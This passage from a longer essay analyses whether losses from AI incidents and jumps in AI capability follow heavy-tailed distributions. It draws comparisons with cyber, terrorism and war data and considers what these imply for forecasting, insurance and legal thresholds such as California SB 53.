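Trout and colleagues see "signs of thickening tails" in the losses from AI agents, and argue from a series of cases that the worst incidents are becoming more serious. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy. In 2025, the solar company Wolf River Electric was suing Google over false claims in its AI search results, which had cost the company contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. Wrongful-death suits followed, and Trout and colleagues expect that each could settle for millions or tens of millions. They also cite studies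 in which AI capabilities improved faster than reliability, and the ability of Anthropic's Mythos models to find and exploit unknown software flaws.

These are good reasons to worry about larger losses, but they don't measure the tail, because the cases were selected and most of the amounts are claims or forecasts. Deadly incidents are also not new to AI as a whole, since eight of the 100 incidents that CSET coded involved deaths. Trout and colleagues are writing about agents built on recent language models, so the older cases don't refute their argument, but they do show that the starting point of the sequence matters.

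A growing number of incidents would also be expected to raise the worst loss, even if the tail had not changed. Trout and colleagues estimate that incidents involving the most advanced AI models doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while usage grew about 4.5-fold a year. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80 percent over the two years, but the number of incidents quadrupled. The largest of n losses from a power law with tail exponent a grows as n^(1/a), so four times as many incidents would make the typical largest loss 4 times as large if a = 1, and about 2.5 times as large if a = 1.5. Trout and colleagues caution that their incident and usage data are too noisy for strong conclusions.

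The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *High Severity Multiple Categories* page reports that the number of incidents with moderate or high severity in several categories almost doubled from 2023 to 2024. This number can rise just because people report more incidents of every kind.

A thicker tail means a lower tail exponent. Doubling every loss would double the worst loss but leave the exponent unchanged. A test for a thicker tail therefore has to compare exponents from two periods, using losses in the same unit, above the same threshold and adjusted for inflation. If a model grades the losses, the same model version has to grade both periods, or MIT's planned change of model could look like a change in the tail.

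The test must also account for changes in the mix of incidents. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Incident Timeline*, the share involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025, as did the share that people caused intentionally. Suppose that fraud losses have a tail exponent of 1 and all other losses an exponent of 2, with the same threshold. If fraud grows from 20 to 40 percent of incidents, the share of losses above 100 times the threshold almost doubles, from 0.21 to 0.41 percent, although neither distribution has changed. An insurer that covers both kinds would be right to raise its prices, but the increase would not be evidence that AI agents had become more dangerous. The test should therefore compare each type of incident separately.

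The main obstacle to detecting a change in the exponent between two periods is the number of losses required. The logarithm of the ratio between the two estimated exponents has a standard error of about √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of losses above the threshold in each period. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the exponent from 1.5 to 1 at the usual 5 percent significance level, an analyst would need about 95 independent losses above the threshold in each period. Detecting a fall from 1.5 to 1.2 would take about 315 in each. With only 50 in each, the exponent would have to fall from 1.5 to below 0.9 for the same chance of detection.

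## Borrowing a tail from cyber losses, expert judgement and theory

Until the incident databases hold enough loss figures, an analyst who needs an estimate has to borrow one from similar losses, expert opinion or a theory of how the damage arises.

Researchers who study insurance for AI agents already borrow cyber data. In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) write that closed claim histories for AI agents "do not yet exist", so they use 25,000 simulated episodes, 1,000 real records of coding agents at work and a database of 10,037 cyber incidents. On the simulated episodes, their pricing method reduced the average error from $17,700 to $569. However, they also wrote the rules that determine the simulated losses, so the result shows that the method can recover those rules but doesn't show that it can predict real claims.

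### A power law in cyber insurance claims

The published fit closest to the problem of AI losses is for cyberattacks and software failures that harm many organisations at once. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) starts from a list of 24 such catastrophes over 30 years, each costing at least $800 million. Only six fall in the last decade, too few for a fit, so the paper adds "cyber kittens", events with several victims and a total loss below $1 billion.

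They used Google's Gemini model to sort cyber insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 and link those with a common cause. This produced more than 150 events from over 5,000 claims, including four of the catastrophes. When they checked 600 claims by hand, they found four errors. They measured each event's size by its number of victims, adjusted for the number of claims available from each year, because deductibles and policy limits distort insured losses.

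The researchers appear to work for an insurer, since the paper analyses confidential claims and encourages "other carriers and re-insurers" to do the same. It does not name their employer.

Henderson and colleagues used Clauset and colleagues' procedure to estimate a density exponent of 1.74, and the power law passed the goodness-of-fit test (p = 0.524). Across 10,000 resamples of the data, the lognormal and the truncated power law fitted slightly better on average than the pure power law, but neither difference was significant. The researchers kept the pure power law because they wanted a worst case.

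The tail exponent is 0.74, so an event ten times as large is about 5.5 times as rare. One printed equation gives this result but mistakenly shows the exponent as 1.74. Because the exponent is below 1, the mean is infinite unless something caps the losses. Each tenfold increase in the cap multiplies the expected loss per event by 10^(1 − 0.74), or about 1.8. Raising the cap from $200 billion to $20 trillion would more than triple the expected loss, although no cyber event on record comes close to either figure.

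Henderson and colleagues calculated return periods relative to MOVEit, a 2023 data theft through file-transfer software that had the most victims in their data.

| Size of event | Average return period in years | Standard deviation in years |
|---|---|---|
| Same as MOVEit | 4.2 | 2.9 |
| 10 times MOVEit | 28 | 40 |
| 100 times MOVEit | 206 | 621 |
| 250 times MOVEit | 474 | 1,904 |
| 1,000 times MOVEit | 906 | 4,486 |

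The last row is probably a mistake. If every row averages the same set of power laws, the average must rise at least as steeply from 250 to 1,000 as from 100 to 250, so the last row should be above 1,600 years. The printed figure would fit an event 500 times as large as MOVEit.

### How reassuring the result is

Henderson and colleagues value a MOVEit-sized event at $2 billion, so an event 100 times as large would cost $200 billion. They consider such a loss massive but not crippling for the global insurance market. Five natural disasters in the last 20 years have each cost more than $100 billion, two of them more than $200 billion. Cyber losses of that size would be much rarer, at one every 206 years.

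The comparison of return periods is fair for a loss of $200 billion, but it is a poor guide to total risk because it covers only one loss size. With a tail exponent below 1, losses between $200 billion and $2 trillion add more to the expected loss than losses between $20 billion and $200 billion.

The average of 206 years is also very uncertain, and a few resamples with extremely long return periods pull it up. The best single fit implies about 127 years (4.2 × 5.5 × 5.5). To calculate expected losses, an analyst should average the annual probabilities rather than the return periods. If two equally plausible fits gave return periods of 30 and 382 years, the average period would be 206 years, but the average annual probability would be 1.8 percent, which corresponds to a return period of 56 years.

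The longer list of catastrophes only partly supports the fit, which implies one event ten times the size of MOVEit about every 28 years. At MOVEit's estimated cost of $1 billion, the list contains nine losses that large in the 28 years from 1998. Henderson and colleagues reply that 82 percent of all the losses on the list occurred between 1998 and 2004. If we count only later years and use the $1.7 billion cost of the CrowdStrike outage as the reference, one event remains, which agrees with the fit. The fit may describe recent years well, but large losses were much more frequent before then.

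The number of victims is also an imprecise measure of cost. The CrowdStrike outage was the most expensive of the four catastrophes but ranked third by victims. The attack on CDK Global, which supplies software to car dealers, cost about $1 billion but ranked seventh, behind three cheaper events.

Henderson and colleagues argue that even their worst case is too pessimistic, because people respond to a growing disaster. During the 2017 NotPetya attack, companies that heard of other victims switched off their computers to avoid infection. Models of Covid predicted better when they accounted for people becoming more cautious as deaths rose. The cost per stolen record also tends to fall as data breaches get larger.

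These are good reasons to expect the tail to become lighter beyond some size. For example, if cost grows as the number of victims to the power g, the tail exponent for cost is 0.74/g, and the mean is finite when g is below 0.74. But the claims data do not show where any such effect begins, and the researchers left it out of their calculation. Feedback also takes time, and an attack that spreads through a shared system within minutes may do most of its damage before anybody can switch off a computer.

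### Three shapes for data breaches

Older studies of data breaches show how much the estimated shape depends on the method. Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, analysed 956 losses of personal data. Above about 70,000 records, they found a power law with a tail exponent of 0.7 ± 0.1. The exponent was stable over time and similar for companies, universities, government agencies and medical institutions. They tested the power law against only one alternative, the stretched exponential, which has a lighter tail than any power law.

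Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016), in *Hype and heavy tails*, tried more than 20 distributions on 2,253 American breaches of all sizes. Only the lognormal passed their test of fit (p = 0.21). They consider Maillart and Sornette's power law indistinguishable from the tail of this lognormal. But their fit is less accurate above 1 million records, where the shape matters most.

*The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy* (Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette, 2015) fitted a power law with a maximum size to 619 breaches of more than 50,000 records each. It estimated that the tail exponent fell from 0.57 in 2007 to 0.37 in 2015, and that the largest possible breach was about 200 million records and growing. Edwards and colleagues found no such growth, but their data cover only the United States.

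The table shows how often a breach of at least 1 million records would reach each of two larger sizes, calculated from the published parameters. The lognormal is Edwards and colleagues' fit for malicious breaches.

| Fit | Mean | Chance of reaching 100 million | Chance of reaching 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law (Maillart and Sornette) | infinite | 1 in 25 | 1 in 130 |
| Power law with a maximum (Wheatley and colleagues, for 2015) | finite | 1 in 18 | 0 |
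| Lognormal (Edwards and colleagues) | finite | 1 in 50 | about 1 in 700 |

The three fits differ by less than a factor of three at 100 million records, a size that breaches had already reached. At 1 billion, they differ on whether such a breach is possible. In December 2016, Yahoo disclosed a theft of data from more than a billion accounts. Edwards and colleagues' fitted lognormal implied only about a 1 percent chance of a breach that large within three years. Wheatley and colleagues' model had a maximum below that size, although they had warned that the maximum might not hold because Facebook alone had data on 1.4 billion users. The Yahoo breach shows the risk of taking a maximum size from past losses, though one event does not prove that the pure power law is right.

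The costs of data breaches appear to have a lighter tail than the number of records breached. Edwards and colleagues cite a formula in which cost grows as the number of records to the power 0.76. Under this formula, a tail exponent of 0.7 for records becomes 0.92 for dollars, which is still too low for a finite mean.

Dacorogna and colleagues found a finite mean loss in a database of more than 200,000 cyber complaints to the French gendarmerie, which polices mainly rural and suburban areas. They call a finite mean a necessary condition for insurability. Their result does not contradict Henderson and colleagues, because a complaint records what one person or company lost, while a catastrophe adds up the losses of everyone affected by the same cause. The loss per victim could have a finite mean even if the number of victims does not.

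### Terrorism and wars

Deaths from terrorism have a longer and better-tested record. *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (Clauset and Woodard, 2012) analyzes 13,274 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2007. For attacks with at least ten deaths, it reports a density exponent of 2.4 (a tail exponent of 1.4), and the power law passed the goodness-of-fit test (p = 0.40). Clauset and Woodard could not rule out the lognormal or the stretched exponential.

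They then removed the 11 September 2001 attack on New York, which killed 2,749 people, and fitted all three distributions to the remaining attacks, the largest of which killed about 500. The table shows the chance of at least one attack as deadly as the one on New York, for the historical period and for three forecasts that assume different numbers of deadly attacks a year.

| Distribution | 1968–2007 | 2012–2021, 400 attacks a year | 2012–2021, 2,000 a year | 2012–2021, 10,000 a year |
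|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 30% | 12% | 46% | 94% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 7% | 31% | 82% |
| Lognormal | 11% | 4% | 19% | 64% |

Under all three distributions, an attack of this size was not a freak event, even though it was more than five times as deadly as any other in the data. That conclusion does not depend on knowing the exact shape of the distribution. The number of attacks affects the forecast more than the choice of distribution does. Similarly, an analyst of AI harms may learn more from a good count of incidents than from another comparison of tail distributions.

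The method assumes that the same process produces small and large attacks. In their *Rejoinder of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014), Clauset and Woodard say that the regular pattern suggests small attacks can help predict large ones, but they call the regularity a puzzle. Without an explanation for it, nobody can say whether AI incidents should follow the same pattern.

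Wars have a heavier tail. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) fits a density exponent of 1.53 to the 51 largest wars between states from 1823 to 2003, and the power law passes the test of fit (p = 0.78). The tail exponent is 0.53, so the mean is infinite unless severity is capped. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025) puts battle deaths in the Second World War at 16.6 million, about 2,100 times the median for interstate wars. The length of a conflict explains only 15 percent of the variation in severity.

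The answer therefore depends largely on the choice of comparison. Given an event above the threshold, the chance that it is at least 100 times the threshold is about 1 in 11 with the exponent for wars, 1 in 30 with the exponent for cyber events and 1 in 630 with the exponent for terrorism. Choosing a narrower category may not resolve this. International attacks make up 12 percent of the terrorism data and have a tail exponent of 0.93, which implies an infinite mean, while the exponent for all attacks together implies a finite one.

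Cyber events seem the best match for failures of AI software, because many customers can depend on the same model, just as many depended on CrowdStrike. But cyber events are a poor match for harms such as discrimination or bad medical advice, which don't spread through a network.

### Lookalike distributions with an added tail

Instead of borrowing a whole distribution, an analyst can borrow the ordinary part and add a separate tail for AI failures. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, gives the example of a warehouse that replaces part of its work with an AI-driven robot. Data from older machines provide a "lookalike" distribution for how long the robot takes to pick an item. The analyst then assumes a small probability ε that something goes badly wrong:

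S(t) = (1 − ε)·S_old(t) + ε·S_extreme(t).

S_old comes from the older machines, and S_extreme is a generalized Pareto distribution with a heavy tail (ξ above zero). Perrier suggests that experts first choose ε and ξ and analysts revise them as data from the robot arrive. A second version starts with the older machines' distribution unchanged and refits it to the new data, changing the type of distribution if the fit is poor.

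The first version accurately represents what is known, but the experts' choice of ξ can determine the result. Suppose that an ordinary task costs 1 unit on average, that ε is 1 percent, and that the extreme distribution has a scale of 10. With ξ = 0.5, extreme failures add 0.2 to the average cost. With ξ = 0.9, they add 1, and with ξ of 1 or more, the average cost is infinite.

Data can correct ε fairly quickly but ξ only slowly. To estimate a ξ of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.1, an analyst needs about 225 extreme failures, or 22,500 tasks if 1 percent of them go badly wrong. Collecting that many may be realistic for a warehouse robot, but not for rare disasters. Until an analyst has enough failures, the method shows what an assumed tail would imply, without giving any evidence that the real tail is like it.

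### What 272 experts expect

The survey by Saeri and colleagues, the source of the dollar bands for the incident ratings, asked experts about 24 types of AI risk. The experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm for each risk within their expertise, covering 2025 to 2030. They assumed at first that nobody would introduce additional safeguards specific to AI. The top level, catastrophic harm, covers more than 1 million deaths, a financial loss of more than $100 billion, or comparable damage of another kind, such as a global collapse of democracy. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design, but had no influence on the analysis, according to the paper.

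The average probability of catastrophic harm was at least 10 percent for 18 of the 24 risks. It was highest for dangerous AI capabilities, at 21.5 percent (95 percent interval: 16.9 to 26.4 percent). With pragmatic, cost-effective safeguards, the average for dangerous capabilities fell to 12 percent, but the average for every risk stayed above 5 percent.

Saeri and colleagues stress that these figures summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. The interval reflects disagreement within the panel but does not account for the possibility that the whole panel is wrong. The experts also had to imagine the safeguards, so they may have had different policies in mind.

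Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower figures, between 0.01 and 0.35 percent by 2030, but those are for a catastrophe that kills at least 800 million people. If we treat the panel's 21.5 percent as the chance of more than 1 million deaths, a power law with a tail exponent between about 0.6 and 1.1 would connect the two results, so they don't necessarily contradict each other. This calculation is generous to the survey, though, because a loss of $100 billion also counts as catastrophic and is much easier to imagine than a million deaths.

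The survey cannot replace a list of losses for estimating a tail. On its page of survey definitions, MIT FutureTech instructed experts to use the highest level when several types of harm were possible, so one answer can mix deaths, dollars and damaged institutions. The question also covered all harm from a risk over five years, so an expert who expected many moderate frauds to total $100 billion could have given the same answer as one who expected a single enormous loss.

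The survey does provide a comparison of risks by people who study them. This can help an analyst decide which disaster scenarios to examine, though the full spread of individual answers would be more useful for that than the average.

### Heavy tails from a threshold

A theory could justify a heavy tail without any loss data if it showed that AI systems must produce one. In *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, Perrier describes a system whose control parameter u, such as computing power or the intensity of attacks, varies randomly. The system stays in a safe state and causes no damage while u is below a critical value u_c. When u exceeds u_c, the system jumps to a different state x, and the damage Y depends on how far x is from the safe state. Perrier argues that Y can then have a power-law tail.

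Whether it does depends on what happens just above the threshold. Perrier's main theorem assumes that x becomes infinitely large as u approaches u_c from above. Suppose that x = (u − u_c)^(−m) and that damage is x^p. Damage exceeds y only when u lies within y^(−1/(mp)) above the threshold, so

P(Y > y) ≈ f(u_c)·y^(−1/(mp)),

where f(u_c) is the probability density of u at the threshold. This is a power law with tail exponent 1/(mp) for almost any distribution of u. It arises in the same way as the power law from dividing by a rate close to zero.

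The theorem itself gives a different formula, in which the chance of damage above y equals the chance that u exceeds the threshold by a margin that shrinks to zero as y grows. This cannot be right for finite damage, because the chance of damage above y would not fall to zero as y grows.

Perrier's own working example does not satisfy the assumption either. It is a fold, a standard model of sudden change, in which x grows as the square root of u − u_c. The new state is therefore close to zero just above the threshold, not infinitely far away. If damage is the square of x, it is proportional to u − u_c and has the same type of tail as u. Damage is exponential if u is exponential, and bounded if u is bounded. Perrier obtains a heavy tail here by choosing a distribution for u with a heavy enough tail.

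In the model, crossing a threshold can produce a heavy tail under particular conditions, but a sudden jump alone is not enough. To apply the model to a real AI system, an analyst would have to identify the control parameter, measure how it varies, and find out how damage behaves just above the threshold. The paper has no data on any of these.

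## How the answer changes capability forecasts

Estimating the chance of a very large jump in AI capability requires extending a fitted curve well beyond the data. The twelve record gains on the ECI, the largest being 6.0 points, are compatible with both an exponential and a power law. The table extends an exponential with the observed mean of 2.15 points and a power law with a tail exponent of 3.1, which covers the two thirds of gains above 1.96 points. The last two columns include the three newer gains, which raise the mean to 2.49 and lower the exponent to 2.4. The table converts points to months at Epoch AI's rate of 14 points a year.

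| Gain in one record | Months of progress | Exponential, 12 gains | Power law, 12 gains | Exponential, 15 gains | Power law, 15 gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points or more | 4 | 10% | 4% | 13% | 8% |
| 10 or more | 9 | 1.0% | 0.4% | 1.8% | 1.4% |
| 20 or more | 17 | 0.009% | 0.05% | 0.03% | 0.3% |
| 30 or more | 26 | 0.0001% | 0.015% | 0.0006% | 0.1% |

For gains of up to 10 points, the exponential gives a higher chance than the power law, by a factor of less than three. At 30 points, the power law's chance is more than a hundred times the exponential's. A lognormal fitted to all fifteen gains gives a 0.2 percent chance at 20 points, close to the power law's.

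The forecast depends even more on the exponent than on the choice between curves. The exponent's 95 percent interval for the fifteen gains runs from 1.1 to 3.8, and across that range the chance of a 20-point gain falls from 6 percent to 0.01 percent. The exponential forecast is also uncertain, since fitting the curve only to the eight gains above the threshold lowers the chance of a 10-point gain from 1.0 percent to 0.013 percent.

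These figures are for the best model in the world. Individual developers make larger jumps, because their competitors' releases don't split their gains into smaller steps. Google's best score rose 10.2 points between Gemini 1.0 Pro and the May 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro. Mantell and Stewart report another big jump in autumn 2026, from 157 for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 166 for Gemini 4 Argon, which did not set an overall record.

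### When a trend line is safe

If gains are independent and exponentially distributed, large and small ones average out. At seven records a year, roughly the recent pace, the standard deviation of total progress is 38 percent of the mean over one year and 17 percent over five. If gains follow a power law with an exponent of 2.4, these figures are only slightly higher, at 44 and 20 percent. With an exponent of 2 or less, gains average out much more slowly.

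A heavy tail doesn't necessarily widen the 90 percent interval. Fitted to the fifteen gains, the exponential implies that nine in ten new gains should be below 5.7 points, while the power law implies that nine in ten should be below 4.5. The two curves agree at the 99th percentile, at about 11.5 points. At the 99.9th percentile, the exponential gives 17 points and the power law gives 30.

Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for a record on 1 January 2027 is 166.2 to 176.4. Epoch AI models the scatter around the trend with Student's t-distribution, which technically has a power-law tail. With 13 record holders and two fitted parameters, the tail exponent is about 11, so huge deviations are far rarer in this model than they would be with an exponent of 2.4. The interval is reasonable for ordinary planning, but the same formula is not suitable for 1-in-1,000 events.

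A change in the rate of progress has caused larger errors in trend-line forecasts than a single jump has. The trend from before reasoning models, extended to November 2026, falls 28 points short of Claude Fable 5.2's score, and the initial jump when reasoning models arrived accounts for only about 5 of those points.

### How far to move after a surprise

Suppose the next record gained 20 points. Under the exponential model, the estimated mean and median gains would both rise by 44 percent. Under the power law, the median would rise by only 8 percent, but the tail exponent would fall from 2.4 to 1.7 and the estimated chance of another gain that large would rise about fivefold. A forecaster who believes the tail is light should therefore suspect that the process has changed, while one who believes it is heavy can keep roughly the same forecast for a typical release and assign a higher probability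 to extreme ones.

Real surprises are smaller and harder to interpret. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) revisits a forecast made on 14 January for METR's time horizon at the end of the year. The best model's time horizon was then about five hours, and the forecast had a median of 24 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 later reached an estimated 12 hours, and by 5 March Cotra expected more than 100 hours by the end of the year. If the January forecast was roughly lognormal, it gave a time horizon above 100 hours about a 1 percent chance.

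Whether this was an overreaction depends on how Cotra should have interpreted the new model. If it was a single jump and growth then returned to the pace implied in January, the time horizon would be about 43 hours at the end of the year. If the horizon kept multiplying by 2.4 every two and a half months, it would be about 530 hours. Cotra's new guess is between the two.

Cotra also had evidence beyond the headline figure. Of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least once. But the 95 percent interval for its horizon was 5.3 to 66 hours. The January forecast implied about 7 hours by then, which is within that interval, so the measurement alone didn't establish a jump.

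In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalls having seen reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. Progress was somewhat faster than before, with the horizon doubling about every 135 days instead of 185, but there were no very large jumps. Their absence is good evidence against a theory that predicted a jump by a particular date. It is only weak evidence against a heavy tail in general, because if each record has a 2 percent chance of a huge gain, twelve records in a row will contain none 78 percent of the time.

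### A forecast based on Mythos Preview

After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, one forecaster published a scenario in which the jump in capability started a new trend. In this scenario, progress had tripled in speed, so the time horizon would double every month instead of every three months. Starting from an estimated 87 hours for Mythos Preview, seven doublings gave 11,136 hours, or more than five years of full-time work, at the end of 2026. The forecaster did not think this was likely and considered the jump probably an outlier.

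Seven monthly doublings from the announcement end in early November, so we can compare the scenario with what happened. If Mythos Preview was about as capable as Claude Fable 5, which scored 162, a tripled rate would have raised the best public score to about 187 by 9 November, and the old rate would have raised it to 171. The record was 174, which implies a rate of about 20 points a year, or 1.4 times the old one. Revisions to the index could explain some of the difference from 171, but not the 13-point shortfall from the fast scenario.

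METR's own tests support the same conclusion. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities continued to grow exponentially, while models remained weaker at tasks that need judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. That result is hard to reconcile with an ability to complete five-year projects, although the scenario concerned only software tasks.

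The forecaster's overall judgement was therefore more accurate than the scenario. Treating Mythos Preview purely as an outlier would have been slightly too cautious, but assuming that two months' rate of progress would continue indefinitely would have been badly wrong.

### How much warning to expect

Suppose a regulator wants to act when the best model comes within W points of some critical capability. The regulator gets no warning if a single record jumps over the whole warning zone. For independent gains and a threshold many records away, the chance of this is

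(1/μ) ∫ S(x) dx, integrated from W upwards,

where μ is the mean gain and S(x) is the chance that a gain exceeds x. For an exponential, this equals e^(−W/μ). The table uses the curves for the fifteen gains.

| Warning zone | Time at 14 points a year | No warning, exponential | No warning, power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 points | 6 months | 6% | 6% |
| 14 points | 12 months | 0.4% | 2.4% |
| 28 points | 24 months | 0.001% | 0.9% |

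Widening the zone works very well if the tail is light, but less well if it is heavy. With a tail exponent of 1.5, which is also consistent with the data, a one-year zone would fail about 24 percent of the time. The problem is worse for outsiders than the chances of failure suggest, because a developer may cross the threshold with an unreleased model.

A score on an index may also be a poor guide to when a practical ability arrives. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures from real work inside AI companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolation for September 2026 is 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's central internal estimate of about 12 minutes. The two figures come from different kinds of task, so the ratio is not purely a forecasting error, but it suggests that models can pass a benchmark threshold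 long before they are equally reliable at work.

Practical abilities could also arrive faster than the index suggests. Cotra points out that people can usually divide a long project into shorter pieces. If AI agents could reliably complete 80-hour tasks and manage one another, they might make progress on projects of any length. Cotra doubts this would fully work, but it could work for many software projects. A modest gain in capability would then cause an enormous jump in the length of projects AI can complete.

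### Scoring forecasts of rare jumps

The usual score for yes-or-no forecasts is the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. The score barely distinguishes between small probabilities. Suppose one forecaster gives a 20-point gain a 0.03 percent chance and another gives it a 0.3 percent chance. If no such gain occurs, their scores differ by less than 0.00001. If one does occur, their scores are almost equally bad, 0.999 and 0.994, although the second forecaster thought the gain ten times as likely.

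The logarithmic score, −ln p for the outcome that occurred, separates them clearly after a jump, at 8.1 against 5.8. But jumps are so rare that this single question would take decades to settle. It is more efficient to score the forecast for the size of every gain. One measure for this is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS),

∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz,

where F(z) is the forecast probability of an outcome no larger than z, y is now the actual outcome, and the bracket is 1 when z is at least y and 0 otherwise. This adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold. Because CRPS is in the same units as the outcome, one enormous outcome can dominate the average across forecasts. Forecasters can limit this by also scoring the logarithm of the outcome.

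The choice of scoring rule can reverse a ranking of models. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) asked language models to forecast events in a simulated strategy game. For continuous quantities, such as a country's treasury, each model gave five percentiles, from the 10th to the 90th. At the longest horizon, models with higher ECI scores did better on the Brier score (a rank correlation of 0.45) but worse on CRPS (−0.42, with a 95 percent interval of −0.72 to −0.02).

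The problem was the upper tail of the forecasts. More capable models detected growth and raised their 90th percentiles to follow it, while their 10th percentiles hardly changed. When growth reversed, the high percentiles were far too high. Merrill and colleagues used artificial data to isolate the cause. The correlation between capability and performance was −0.62 on epidemics that grew exponentially and then declined, but +0.61 on series with linear growth and similar crashes.

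The same pattern appeared in real data on Covid, house prices, hyperinflation and measles, but not influenza. Telling models what the data measured reversed the effect for Covid cases but made no difference for hyperinflation. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned that currency reform could stabilise prices in Brazil, but its median forecasts were still about seven million times too high.

The study gives reason not to extrapolate growth too confidently, but it doesn't show that fat upper tails are always wrong. Its highest percentile was the 90th, so it doesn't test how well models forecast 1-in-1,000 events. It does show why a forecaster should publish percentiles as well as the probability of crossing one threshold.

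### Forecasting under several tail models

A forecaster can avoid choosing a single tail by following these steps.

1. Define the quantity, the date and whose models count. Say how to measure the outcome if the present tests become too easy, a risk that Cotra saw for METR's tasks in March.

2. Fit every plausible distribution to the same gains above the same threshold. For the ECI, eleven of the fifteen gains are at least 1.96 points.

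3. Allow for uncertainty in each fit. Let n be the number of gains above the threshold x_min, q their share of all gains, L the sum of ln(xᵢ/x_min) and E the sum of xᵢ − x_min. If all orders of magnitude for the unknown parameter are equally plausible beforehand, the chance of a gain above x is q(1 + ln(x/x_min)/L)^(−n) for the power law and q(1 + (x − x_min)/E)^(−n) for the exponential.

4. Weight the distributions by how well they explain the data. The eleven gains are 1.3 times as probable under the exponential, so equal starting weights become 57 percent for the exponential and 43 percent for the power law.

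5. Average the probabilities, not the exponents or the waiting times.

| Gain in one record | Exponential | Power law | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points or more | 0.4% | 2.5% | 1.3% |
| 20 or more | 0.005% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 30 or more | 0.0003% | 0.4% | 0.2% |

Beyond 20 points, nearly all of the average comes from the power law. Even a forecaster who gave the power law a starting weight of only 10 percent would get 0.07 percent at 20 points, about twelve times the exponential's figure. Forecasters therefore need to publish their starting weights. A full forecast would also include a lognormal and a power law with a limit.

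6. Add separate scenarios for a change in the rate of progress, including more frequent records.

7. After each new record, multiply each distribution's weight by the probability density it gave to the actual gain, then rescale the weights to add up to 1. A distribution that keeps predicting badly will lose its influence, though with about seven records a year, the weights in the far tail will mostly reflect the starting assumptions for a long time.

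## How the answer changes safety margins, insurance and legal thresholds

Regulators and insurers often have to choose a single number, such as a legal threshold or a financial reserve, whereas a forecaster can publish a range of probabilities. Two distributions that give similar probabilities for ordinary losses can lead to very different choices.

Suppose the median AI incident costs $100,000 and one in a hundred costs more than $10 million. A lognormal with σ = 1.98 matches both figures, and so does a power law that starts at $44,000 and has a tail exponent of 0.85. The table assumes 1,000 incidents a year.

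| Loss of at least | Lognormal | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 10 a year | 10 a year |
| $100 million | one in 4 years | 1.4 a year |
| $1 billion | one in about 600 years | one in 5 years |
| $10 billion | one in about 330,000 years | one in 35 years |

The chance that an incident causes a loss above $1 billion is 1.6 in a million under the lognormal and 200 in a million under the power law. A complete list of 1,000 exact losses would distinguish the two distributions, because they also differ for smaller losses (12 percent exceed $1 million under the lognormal and 7 percent under the power law). No such list exists for AI. Even if it did, losses could follow the lognormal up to $10 million and a power law beyond that.

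### Legal thresholds

The $1 billion threshold appears in *California SB 53* (2025), the state's law on advanced AI models. It defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind listed in the law, such as expert-level help with creating certain weapons.

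The definition specifies how large an incident must be but not how likely. Suppose that one developer's models cause a tenth of the incidents in the example, all of the listed kinds. The developer should expect a billion-dollar incident about every 50 years if harms follow the power law and about every 6,000 years if they follow the lognormal. A court might well consider the risk material in the first case and negligible in the second, so the developer's legal duties could depend on the shape of the tail, which nobody has measured.

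Legislators lowered the casualty threshold while drafting the bill, from 100 people in an earlier California State Assembly analysis to 50 in a later one. Under a power law with exponent a, halving a threshold multiplies the number of events above it by 2^a, or about 1.8 if a is 0.85. Under the lognormal, halving the financial threshold from $1 billion to $500 million would multiply the number by about five. The exact threshold therefore matters more when the tail is lighter.

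Gomez and colleagues criticise SB 53 for having no rule for adding up related incidents. If one faulty update caused twenty separate losses of $60 million each, the total would be $1.2 billion, but no single loss would reach the law's threshold. This gap is also more serious when the tail is light, because a large total then usually consists of many moderate losses.

Other laws set different thresholds or leave them vague. The EU's rules on digital resilience in finance include a threshold of €100,000, which is close to the median loss in the example. Nearly half of the incidents would exceed it under either distribution, so a regulator could estimate the number of reports without knowing anything about the tail. The EU's AI Act refers to "serious harm to a person's health", but Gomez and colleagues note that it gives developers no measurable level of seriousness. Without one, nobody can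 calculate how often incidents will exceed the threshold.

Requiring reports of losses below the catastrophic threshold would also provide evidence about the tail. Three years without a billion-dollar loss would be unsurprising under either distribution, with a probability of 55 percent under the power law and over 99 percent under the lognormal. Three years without a $100 million loss would have a probability of only 1 percent under the power law but 48 percent under the lognormal.

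### Expected shortfall and its failure

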